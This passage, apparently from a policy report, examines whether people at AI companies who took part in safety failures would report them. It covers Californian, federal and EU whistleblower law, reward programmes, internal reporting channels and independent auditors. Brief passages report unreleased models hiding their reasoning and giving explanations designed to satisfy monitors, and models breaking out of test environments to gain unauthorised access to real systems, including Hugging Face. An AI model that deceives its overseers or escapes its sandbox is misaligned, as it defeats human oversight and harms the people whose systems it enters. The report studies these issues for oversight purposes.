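The same uncertainty applies to a report that Axios published on 24 November 2026, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources said that the most advanced unreleased models increasingly concealed their reasoning and gave explanations designed to satisfy human monitors. Some wanted training to stop, and some employees feared that executives would put profits first. Anthropic replied that it might hold back releases even at a cost, and OpenAI said that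 it had adopted new safety requirements.

Axios did not name the employees. They may have trained the models, tested them or only heard about them. International Business Times UK reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time in early trading that same day. Nothing shows that the Axios report caused the fall, but employees who own shares could reasonably worry that such a disclosure would cost them money.

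| Who spoke in 2026 | Named? | Current or former staff | Worked on what they criticised? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitzig and Sharma | Yes | Both had just resigned | Unclear for Hitzig; Sharma led safety research at the company he criticised | Advertising; company values and wider dangers |
| Coxon | Yes | Had just resigned | Yes, he helped to train models | The race to build superintelligence |
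| Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch | Yes | Current | Hubinger and Steele work on safety; unclear for Kirsch | Future dangers and the pace of development |
| Employees interviewed by The New York Times | No | Current | Unknown | The pace of development |
| Palisade's speakers | Yes | Both | Many worked on safety | Human extinction |
| Axios's sources in November | No | Unclear | Unknown | Unreleased models that mislead their testers |

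### Whether anyone has reported their own part

AIWI presents none of its 22 cases as an insider reporting their own part in a failure. This is weaker evidence of deterrence than it looks, because a participant who talks to a journalist anonymously has good reason to leave out their own role. Some of the 16 anonymous cases could therefore come from participants.

Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, is at least a partial exception. He had helped gather the data used to train the models behind ChatGPT, and in October 2024 he told The New York Times, under his own name, that OpenAI's use of copyrighted material broke the law, which OpenAI denied. But he had less to fear from the law than a briber who confesses, because the lawsuits over training data were against the company. The practice was also company policy, and many people had carried it out.

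Companies have also disclosed their own failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, PBS reports. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. A company's announcement spreads the blame and does not show that an engineer who set up the test would have spoken up if managers had wanted silence. Hugging Face might also have traced the attack itself, and economic models predict more confessions when discovery is likely.

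These cases show that people who build AI systems will criticise the work in public, sometimes at great personal sacrifice. They are much weaker evidence about whether someone who personally hid a test result would speak up. Shared guilt could explain the lack of clear confessions, but so could confidentiality terms, anonymity or there being few such failures to confess.

### What surveys reveal about silence

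AIWI has also tried to reach people who have not spoken publicly. It sent anonymous survey links to staff at leading AI companies through its own network, with a separate link for each company, and later made a public call for responses. Its founder, Karl Koch, gave interim results in 2025 in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

| Subject of the question | Interim result |
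|---|---|
| Confidence in judging whether something is a serious risk | Low for about half |
| Confidence that the government would understand a concern and act on it | Low or absent for everyone |
| Knowledge of organisations that support whistleblowers | More than 90% knew of none |
| Knowledge of the employer's internal reporting policy | 55% did not know about a policy that their company claimed to have, or where to find it |

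In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, an article on a Californian law, Ganz and Koch repeat the finding about government without saying how many people answered. The number matters because if 10 people chosen at random all gave the same answer, the true share of staff who would give it could still plausibly be as low as 74%. With 100 people, it would be unlikely to be below 97%. AIWI's respondents were also not chosen at random, and people who already worried about speaking up may have been more willing to take part.

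The answers suggest reasons for silence other than guilt. Someone who can't tell whether a test result is alarming may say nothing even if she had no part in producing it. One respondent expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, and another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedures worked. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a later study in which AI workers with safety concerns kept quiet in meetings because they feared damage to their reputations. A bystander could have all of these worries, but a participant could also fear having to explain what she had signed.

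AIWI is now running a longer survey with Coventry University, open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI says the survey covers what concerns people have, what stops them from speaking, how companies assess concerns and which channels staff use. To measure how involvement affects reporting, the survey would also have to ask whether respondents had helped to build, test or approve what worried them, and whether they had reported it. The results would then include some people who kept quiet, though others might hesitate to admit their part even in an anonymous survey.

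## Laws, rewards and company procedures for AI staff who took part

Before an employee reports a failure she helped cause, she may need both legal protection from retaliation by her employer and immunity from action by prosecutors, regulators or customers over her earlier conduct. The whistleblower laws that apply to AI staff mostly protect against retaliation. Where they grant immunity, it covers disclosing information but not the earlier conduct.

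### Why protection from retaliation is worth less to a participant

In the earlier model of an AI company, a participant gains 20 from the failure, would lose 100 if someone discovered it, and expects to lose 10 through retaliation for reporting it. Suppose the 100 consists of 30 from a legal penalty, 60 from losing the job, and 10 from damage to shares and reputation. The table shows how different laws would change the participant's choice.

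| What the law does | Value of reporting | Participant reports if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −110 | Never reports |
| Forbids retaliation, but lets the company dismiss the participant for the original failure | −100 | Never reports |
| Cancels the legal penalty only | −80 | 83% |
| Forbids retaliation and any dismissal | −40 | 50% |
| Cancels the legal penalty and forbids retaliation and any dismissal | −10 | 25% |

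An effective ban on retaliation removes everything a bystander would lose by reporting, but only 10 of the 110 the participant would lose. The participant cares more about whether the company can still dismiss them for the conduct that the report reveals.

### California's general whistleblower law

Most companies that build the largest AI models have their headquarters in California. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, calls section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at these companies. The section bars employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a suspected breach of any law or regulation to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause for the suspicion, not proof.

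Section 1102.5 has no exception for employees who took part in the breach. The text on Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* confirms that it also applies when reporting is part of the employee's job, so it can cover a safety evaluator. Motive is irrelevant, according to *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a guide by the law firm Work Lawyers. An engineer who reports only because he fears that a colleague will report first therefore has the same protection as one who reports out of remorse.

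The law is most useful before anyone has done anything wrong. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, states that an employee who refuses to join in an activity that would break the law also counts as a whistleblower. In the release-report example, the evaluator could refuse to sign, and the company would have no misconduct of hers to cite as grounds for dismissal.

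Once she has signed, her position is weaker. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the employer's decision to punish her. Since 2024, the law has presumed that it did if the employer acts within 90 days. The employer can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. If an engineer's own report reveals that he deleted a safety test, the company has such a reason. Its argument would be stronger if it had dismissed other people for similar omissions, and weaker if managers had known about the deletion and done nothing until he reported it.

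An employer that proves this defence owes the employee nothing, and Work Lawyers cites a 2025 appeal decision that also denied legal fees in that situation. With the figures in the table, an engineer who would otherwise report when discovery is more likely than not could decide never to report because of the defence.

Section 1102.5 gives no immunity from prosecution or from a customer's lawsuit. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act does grant immunity from criminal and civil liability, but only for disclosing a trade secret. LawAI explains that this covers an employee who reveals the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer could therefore show the test log to his own lawyer before deciding what to do. The log would still prove that he deleted the test, and the immunity would not apply if nobody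 suspected a breach of the law.

### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53, a law written for AI developers, took effect at the beginning of 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*). It covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and sets stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

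Under SB 53, employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model evading its developer's or user's control, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

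The missing test in the release-report example would probably not qualify under SB 53's definition. In that test, the model gave working help to a person who wanted to carry out a cyberattack, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition excludes attacks directed by a human, however much damage they cause. LawAI also worries that uncertainty may deter employees from reporting, because they cannot calculate whether a new kind of risk would reach the threshold.

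The San Francisco Public Press traced how legislators narrowed the protections in the last weeks before the bill passed. The bill's text covers a danger as well as an injury, so the outlet is too pessimistic when it describes reports made before any harm occurs as unprotected. Its criticism of the high threshold is better founded, because laws for aviation, cars and railways protect staff who report much smaller hazards.

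Another part of SB 53, more useful in the example, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. If the company had promised in its framework to test its model for help with cyberattacks, and then implied in public that it had followed the framework, leaving out the test could break the law. Any employee, not only those with safety roles, could then report it under section 1102.5. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the company might argue that its engineer sincerely thought the test was faulty.

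Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but only from the large developer. An engineer faces no personal penalty under the law, so the attorney general has nothing to waive in exchange for his report. This removes one reason for silence, but it also means SB 53 cannot prompt insiders to race to report first, as cartel leniency does.

The engineer might still fear prosecution or a lawsuit under other laws. SB 53 keeps employees' reports out of public records, but the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, so an admission could reach an agency with the power to act on it. Before sharing a report, the attorney general must consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but is not required to consider the employee's legal position.

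A court can order a company to stop retaliating while a case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff. The company may still discipline the employee for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". Courts have not settled whether deleting a test is unrelated to a report about the deletion. If they decide that it is, the rule would protect a participant much less than a bystander.

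### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

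The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The danger would not have to threaten 50 lives. They could report to managers, regulators, law enforcement or members of Congress, and no contract could take these rights away.

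The bill forbids retaliation for "any lawful act" of providing information. The word "lawful" describes the disclosure, so the engineer would not lose protection simply because the deletion he reported was illegal. OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, the text of an American law for airline and aircraft workers, withdraws protection from an employee who deliberately causes a safety violation without the employer's direction. The AI bill uses that law's complaint procedure but omits this exclusion.

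Under the aviation rule, an engineer who deleted a test on his own initiative could lose protection, while one who followed a manager's order would keep it. Engineers would therefore have a reason to save evidence of such orders, and managers would have a reason to avoid putting them in writing. The AI bill avoids this problem, but the procedure it borrows still lets an employer win by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The bill offers neither a reward nor immunity for the original failure.

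*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), recommends, among other changes, protecting an employee who refuses an order she reasonably believes is unlawful, as California already does. It also recommends removing the need to show that the company failed to respond appropriately, because an employer could point to any response, however superficial. This requirement could be especially difficult for a participant who had helped to design the response, because she would have to argue that her own work was inadequate.

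Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to mention shares explicitly. An employee who wins her case would get twice her lost pay, with interest, but the courts have not settled how to treat shares she had not yet fully earned. If she lost $400,000 in salary and $3 million in such shares, double pay would bring her $800,000. If a court refused to compensate her for the shares, she would still be $2.6 million worse off than if she had kept quiet.

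Congress could also weaken California's law. A separate proposal would set federal safety rules for the most powerful models and, for three years, override state laws on how companies build them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In September, its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. If SB 53's duties disappeared, section 1102.5 would probably remain because it is a general employment law, but employees could report violations of fewer state rules.

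### The European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends those standards to reports about breaches of the Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, protection from retaliation did not apply automatically to such reports until 2 August 2026. Some countries may still be slow to put that protection into national law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

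The Directive covers employees, contractors and suppliers. It also protects people who help someone to report, and colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work (European Union, 2021). If the safety evaluator asked another signatory to help her find the earlier draft, the Directive could protect both of them.

Its immunity is broader than that of the American trade secrets law. Better Regulation's *Article 21 Measures for protection against retaliation* reproduces the relevant article, under which people who report correctly incur no liability "of any kind" for the report, including for breaking a confidentiality agreement, if they reasonably believed the report was necessary to reveal a breach. The immunity does not cover the reported breach itself. If the engineer handed over the log, the company could not sue him for it, but whether he could be punished for deleting the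 test would still depend on national law.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, runs a confidential reporting tool. The Office promises to acknowledge reports within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it has authority over the case. Since 2 August it has also had formal powers to investigate the companies that make these models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". These dialogues could still make it riskier for staff to stay silent if officials ask about particular tests, though a demand for every record would increase that risk more.

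Some failures are not yet reportable. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed parts of the AI Act. An employee in Europe therefore has to work out both whether her company broke a rule and whether that rule applies yet. An employee who took part in the failure has more to lose by guessing wrong, because she would have admitted her part without gaining the protection she expected.

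### Rewards for people who took part

A reward can make up for losses that immunity cannot prevent, such as losing a career or valuable shares. The main American programmes differ in how they treat claimants who share the blame. The table compares the SEC's programme, the False Claims Act and three schemes that the Justice Department introduced in 2024 and 2025.

| Programme | What it offers | Treatment of participants |
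|---|---|---|
| SEC | 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected, if these exceed $1 million | A conviction connected with the case rules out an award. Culpability can reduce it, and the SEC does not count sanctions based mainly on conduct that the claimant directed, planned or initiated |
| False Claims Act | 15% to 30% of the money recovered | A court can reduce the share of someone who planned and initiated the fraud. A conviction for taking part removes it |
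| Justice Department corporate whistleblower awards (2025 terms) | Up to 30% of the first $100 million forfeited | Excludes people who played a meaningful part in the crime, but can pay someone whose role was minimal |
| Justice Department antitrust rewards (2025 terms) | 15% to 30% of criminal fines of at least $1 million | Excludes anyone who forced others to take part or was clearly the leader or originator |
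| Justice Department self-disclosure scheme for individuals (2024 terms) | An agreement not to prosecute, but no money | Meant for participants, who must cooperate and give up their profits. Excludes chief executives, chief financial officers and organisers |

Only the self-disclosure scheme is mainly about immunity. The SEC can pay a participant without protecting them from prosecution, so someone can receive both a reward and a prison sentence. This happened to the Swiss bank whistleblower, whose reward came from the tax authority's programme. A guilty employee may therefore need to reach an agreement with prosecutors before claiming a reward from another agency.

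All five programmes treat leaders worse than minor participants. This seems fair, but it may weaken the pressure on everyone else to report, as the cartel experiment that excluded ringleaders from leniency suggests.

These programmes cover AI companies only in some circumstances. A misleading safety report could matter to the SEC if it also misled investors, which is more relevant to Anthropic's staff now that the company has listed its shares. The False Claims Act could apply if a company used false safety claims to sell a model to the US government. The Justice Department's schemes apply only if there was a crime. If all the report did was mislead ordinary customers, perhaps none of the five programmes would apply.

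SB 53 and the federal bill offer no rewards. If California gave a whistleblower 30% of the largest penalty for one violation, the reward would be $300,000. The average Anthropic employee would lose more than that if the company's shares fell by 1% from their listing price. A reward of this size might persuade a contractor or a junior employee with few or no shares, but it could not offset what most established staff stand to lose.

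### How rewards can change what managers share

The earlier finding that very large rewards can reduce whistleblowing comes from a model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan. As Collier describes it, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who can then fix the defect or report it to the authorities. With moderate rewards, managers tell workers about defects, and workers fix most of them and occasionally report one.

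A larger reward could stop the manager from sharing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose he gains 50 if a defect is repaired and loses 200 if it is reported externally. If there is a 10% chance that the worker will report the defect once he tells her, his expected gain from telling her is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25, so he tells her. If a larger reward raises that chance to 40%, his expected gain is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 200 = −50, so he keeps the defect to himself. The larger reward would then eliminate reports and leave the defect unrepaired.

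Zheng acknowledges that his model is theoretical. He mentions Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder tightly controlled information about its faulty devices, as an example of the harm that secrecy can do, but whistleblower rewards were not the reason for that secrecy. A manager at an AI company could not easily hide a test result from the engineer who ran the test, but could hide it from the evaluator, who would then sign the report without knowing about it. The evaluator would be less culpable, but also less able to reveal the problem. A system that automatically gave evaluators every test result would make results harder to hide from them.

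Rewards for external reports could also affect how many people report internally. An employee may skip the internal channel if only an outside agency will pay her. The SEC tries to prevent this by treating someone who reports internally first as if she had contacted the agency on that same date, provided she does so within 120 days. A company also has more reason to take an internal report seriously if ignoring it could lead to an external one.

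These two effects work against each other. Suppose an evaluator values the repair of a problem at 15 and expects to lose 10 by reporting it internally. If the company repairs half of the problems that staff report, reporting is worth 0.5 × 15 − 10 = −2.5, and she stays silent. If the threat of external reports pushes the company to repair 80%, reporting is worth 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2, and she reports internally. But if an external report would leave her 30 better off, she would go straight to the agency.

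A participant also has reason to avoid the internal channel because reporting there gives her employer a confession without giving her immunity from prosecution. The 120-day rule helps her keep a claim to a reward, but someone else could go to a prosecutor first. An outside reward is therefore more likely to encourage participants to report internally if the company also offers them leniency.

### Written policies and internal channels

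Companies can remove some penalties that the state cannot. When a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, staff can see what it has promised and outsiders can check whether it keeps those promises. OpenAI has published its policy, but this achieves little if staff do not know about it, and AIWI's interim survey suggests that many do not.

A company that promises not to punish employees for reporting misconduct may still be free to punish them for their part in it, so a useful policy would also state how much reporting reduces the penalty and define the exceptions. For example, it could rule out dismissal for an employee who reports an omitted test within ten days. An engineer could then compare the expected penalty for reporting, such as a warning, with the expected penalty for being caught, such as dismissal.

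Staff might doubt that the company would keep a promise of leniency. A large developer could make the promise more credible by including it in the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, which must describe the internal practices that ensure the company follows it. Breaking the promise could then arguably violate state law, since failing to comply with the framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The company could still withdraw the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. It would also need to honour the old promise for people who had already reported, or few would trust the new one.

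SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for staff with the relevant safety roles and to send the reporter monthly updates. LawAI thinks other employees can most likely use the channel to report breaches of the law. It also found that an employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. If she lacked reasonable cause and the company discovered who she was, she might have no claim under SB 53.

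Anonymity is harder to keep when few people know the facts. Only the engineer in the example knows that the omission was deliberate, so a report that mentioned this would identify him. Leaving it out would protect him but make the report less useful.

Anonymity also conflicts with leniency, because a company cannot reduce the penalty of someone it cannot identify. One solution is to give each reporter a private code and a record of when they reported. The engineer could stay anonymous at first and later use the code to prove that he came forward before the evaluator. He would still have to trust whoever ran the system not to trace him.

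### Routes around the managers involved

An employee is unlikely to confess to a manager who approved the failure. With a separate route to a board member or an independent office, the people a report could embarrass don't decide what happens to it. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, then its main safety policy, Anthropic promised a way to send board members complaints about the officer in charge of the policy.

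SB 53 makes a similar exception. Large developers must share internal reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but they do not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The manager in the release-report example may be neither, in which case the law would not stop the company from asking him to help investigate the complaint, and he might recognise the evaluator from the details.

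Schmolke and Utikal found that victims reported misconduct less often to an authority that had gained from it, which gives some support for choosing an independent recipient. Board members who own shares may gain from an on-time release, just as the manager does. A reporting route that bypasses the manager therefore works best if it ends with someone who has the power to delay the release and no financial interest in it.

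### Separate sign-offs and no-blame reviews

If everyone signs the same statement that a release report is complete, everyone is exposed when part of it is false. The Camorra boss who told each of his gunmen to fire at least once deliberately exposed them all in the same way. Separate sign-offs would make each person answerable only for their own part. The engineer would confirm the results, the evaluator would confirm that the list of tests was complete, and the manager would take responsibility for the release decision. The evaluator could then reveal a false result without admitting that she had vouched for it.

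There is no direct evidence that this makes people more willing to report. It could also create gaps, because each person might assume the missing test was someone else's responsibility. The evaluator's statement would protect her only if she had access to the full test records, and a manager could still pressure her to sign it. Each form should therefore include space for objections, so an employee can record a doubt without choosing between signing and refusing.

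A no-blame review looks for the causes of a failure without trying to punish anyone. The large rise in Danish air traffic controllers' reports suggests that people admit more when they have less to fear, although Denmark changed several rules at once. An AI company could use the same approach when a software error or an unclear instruction causes a test to go missing. The company might then learn about many small omissions before they become normal.

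The approach would fail if staff could use it to excuse deliberate deception. The company would need a separate rule for intentional acts, such as a reduced penalty for anyone who confesses before an investigation starts. It would also have to admit that it cannot promise complete secrecy, because regulators or people suing the company might obtain the review's notes, which could then be used against an employee who had described her mistake frankly. Keeping names out of the notes would help, but not if only one person could have made the mistake.

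### An outside inquiry and the cost of silence

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. According to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026), the agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not established that either company broke the law.

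The investigation could make silence riskier. A demand for documents raises the chance that someone will find a problem even if every participant keeps quiet. It also creates a new danger for anyone who hides the problem, because federal law allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation. An engineer who deleted a test log before the inquiry might have broken only a company rule, but deleting the remaining copies now could be a serious crime.

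With the payoffs in the first table, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 60% would persuade a participant to report if the law prevented dismissal, even without immunity from a legal penalty. If the company could still dismiss the participant, the chance would have to be at least 83%, even with immunity. An inquiry and a promise of leniency therefore work better together than either does alone.

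The inquiry also affects which failures count as illegal. The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which does not require a law specific to AI. If a company misled customers about a model's safety, an employee might have reasonable cause to suspect a breach of federal law. Section 1102.5 could then protect her report even if the danger fell far below SB 53's threshold. More failures therefore break a rule than it first appears, though failures in internal reports that customers never see probably still do not.

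There is no public evidence that the investigation has led any employee to confess. It could discourage confessions at first, if lawyers advise staff to say as little as possible. Motta and Polo's model predicts confessions after an investigation begins because leniency is still available, but the FTC has no published programme that would let an AI engineer exchange a confession for immunity.

### Options for the engineer, evaluator and manager

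The best course for each person in the release-report example depends on how far the failure has progressed. The table covers the case where they work in California and the missing test makes a public safety statement misleading.

| Stage | Engineer | Evaluator | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone signs | Can restore the test and has little to confess | Can refuse to sign, with protection if signing would lead to a breach of the law | Can delay the release |
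| After the release, with no inquiry | Can report, but the company has a reason to dismiss him | Can report, and her smaller part makes dismissal harder to justify | Can correct the report, but may lose his bonus and position |
| After a regulator demands records | Has more reason to speak, and must keep the log | Can give the regulator the earlier draft | Has more reason to speak, and must keep his messages |

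The engineer gains least from the existing laws. A ban on retaliation does not settle whether the company can dismiss him for the deletion, and reward programmes may treat him as the person who started the wrongdoing. Lenient treatment for staff who report by a deadline would help him most, because he knows why the test disappeared and could explain it before anyone else works it out. The company might fairly insist on moving him to another job, but if it insisted on dismissing him, he probably wouldn't tell it what happened.

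The evaluator is in a better position because she did not delete the test and has an earlier draft that could support her report. A separate sign-off would have limited her responsibility, and a way to report without going through the manager would mean she didn't need permission from someone she is accusing. Her main uncertainty is whether the company would treat her failure to ask questions as an honest mistake. The company could remove that doubt by promising not to dismiss anyone for an incomplete check that they report themselves.

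The manager can correct the failure himself, so a law against retaliation by his superiors helps him only if they want the failure hidden. He may also be the hardest to persuade to report, since he would have to admit approving the release and could lose his bonus. But denying him leniency altogether, like denying it to a ringleader, would reduce the pressure on the engineer and evaluator to report before he does. Giving him a smaller reduction in penalty than his staff would keep some of that pressure without treating them all as equally responsible.

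A regulator's demand for records could also weaken the manager's threat to reveal the deletion. Once investigators have the log, the draft and the messages, the manager has little left to reveal, and the engineer has more to gain by explaining what the records mean.

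## Outside reviewers who are paid by, or have signed off for, the developer

The outside reviewer in the release-report example does not work for the AI company, so the company cannot dismiss him. But it pays him, controls which models and documents he sees, and may have a say in what he publishes. Endorsing the report gives him another reason to stay silent, because saying later that it is misleading would mean admitting that he missed something.

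Suppose the company's future work is worth 50 to the reviewer, and he would lose 20 in reputation by admitting the mistake. If he corrects his endorsement, he loses both, or 70 in total. If he stays silent and someone else exposes the missing test, he loses the work and 60 in reputation, or 110 in total. He therefore corrects himself only if the chance of exposure is above 64%. If an independent body chose and paid reviewers, he would lose only the 20 by correcting himself, and the threshold would fall to 18%. If the company still paid him but he had never endorsed the report, he would lose only the 50 by raising the problem, and the threshold would be 45%.

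Researchers have measured the effect of payment in environmental audits and, less directly, the effect of a past endorsement in financial ones.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Each factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator to change this arrangement.

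Under the old system, an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, but hardly anyone checked the reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

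The study covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
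- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare how honest the two groups of audits were.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
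| Particle readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found 59% of readings above it. The reform removed most false reporting but did not end it, as the first two rows show. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the fall, and a few extreme readings increased the estimate.

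Some audit firms worked under both systems. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the reformed system, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The first three parts of the reform began together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, since an auditor could take the higher pay without working harder if nobody checked the work, and checks would do less if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor. The AI reviewer's payoffs illustrate this. If an independent body pays him, a 20% chance that a second reviewer will expose the missing test is enough to make him correct his endorsement, because the threshold is 18%. If the company pays him, the threshold rises to 64%, and a 20% chance is not enough.

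There is some evidence for the separate effects of accuracy pay and back-checks. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, but the pay began everywhere at once, so another change at the same time could explain the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at factories under the old system.

The audit firms that worked under both systems had helped mislead the regulator, yet they reported more honestly once the incentives changed. However, nobody asked them to correct their earlier reports. An honest reading at one factory does not expose a false one at another, so the auditors could report more honestly without admitting what they had done before.

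### Whether a new auditor finds old errors

In financial auditing, a senior accountant called the partner leads the audit and approves a company's accounts year after year. A partner who discovers an old error may have to admit a mistake and explain why they approved the accounts. Since 2002, American partners have had to hand over a client after five years instead of seven, but their firm can keep the client.

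Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, identified changes of audit partner from the names on letters between companies and the SEC. After a change, companies were no more or less likely to misstate their accounts than companies that kept the same partner, but they discovered and announced more errors in past accounts. This would be expected if the previous partner had missed errors or preferred not to reopen them. The new partner can raise these errors without admitting a personal mistake, although the audit firm still has one to admit.

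Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Audit Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, compared how long misstatements lasted under auditors who had been with their clients for different lengths of time. They measured tenure only up to the start of the misstatement, so the misstatement's length could not affect the measure. Misstatements were about 9.4% shorter under recently appointed auditors than under those with medium-length tenure, and 6.4% longer under long-standing ones. A misstatement that would last 24 months under an auditor with medium-length tenure would last about 22 months under a new auditor and 25 or 26 under a long-standing one.

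The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 provided a further test, because its clients had to find new auditors whether or not their accounts were sound. Singer and Zhang compared former Andersen clients whose misstatements had begun in 2000 or 2001 with similar companies that kept their auditor. The former Andersen clients' misstatements ended significantly sooner. But after the Enron scandal, the new auditors had unusually good reason to distrust Andersen's work, so an ordinary change of auditor might have a smaller effect.

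More recent figures come from *Data Points* (2025), published by the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Of the companies that announced a major correction of their accounts between 2005 and 2024, 29% had changed auditors in the previous year, compared with about 11% of all companies. The new auditor may have found the error, but companies with bad accounts may also be more likely to fall out with their auditors.

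Even the better studies do not separate the fear of admitting a mistake from other explanations. Singer and Zhang suggest that auditors grow close to their clients or become complacent through repetition, and a complacent auditor does not know there is a mistake to admit. The accounting news site CPA Practice Advisor reports their conclusion that changing the partner does not fully substitute for changing the firm. That could be because a firm is reluctant to expose its own errors, or because colleagues at the same firm share habits and want to keep the client.

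Although a new auditor may be better at finding old errors, rotation may also make new ones more likely. Cheynel and Zhou (2024) estimate in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting* that auditors who stay longer can produce better audits at lower cost, which makes clients less likely to misstate their accounts.

### The terms on which evaluators test AI models

Much of the public information about the terms AI evaluators work under comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models. It published its first evaluation, of GPT-4 and Claude, in March 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that this evaluation was not an audit. Non-disclosure agreements covered all the work, and METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found.

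By 2025, METR could publish its results, but OpenAI reviewed its report on GPT-5 first. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what METR had removed, including details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said the removals did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. Readers cannot check this because they cannot see the removed text.

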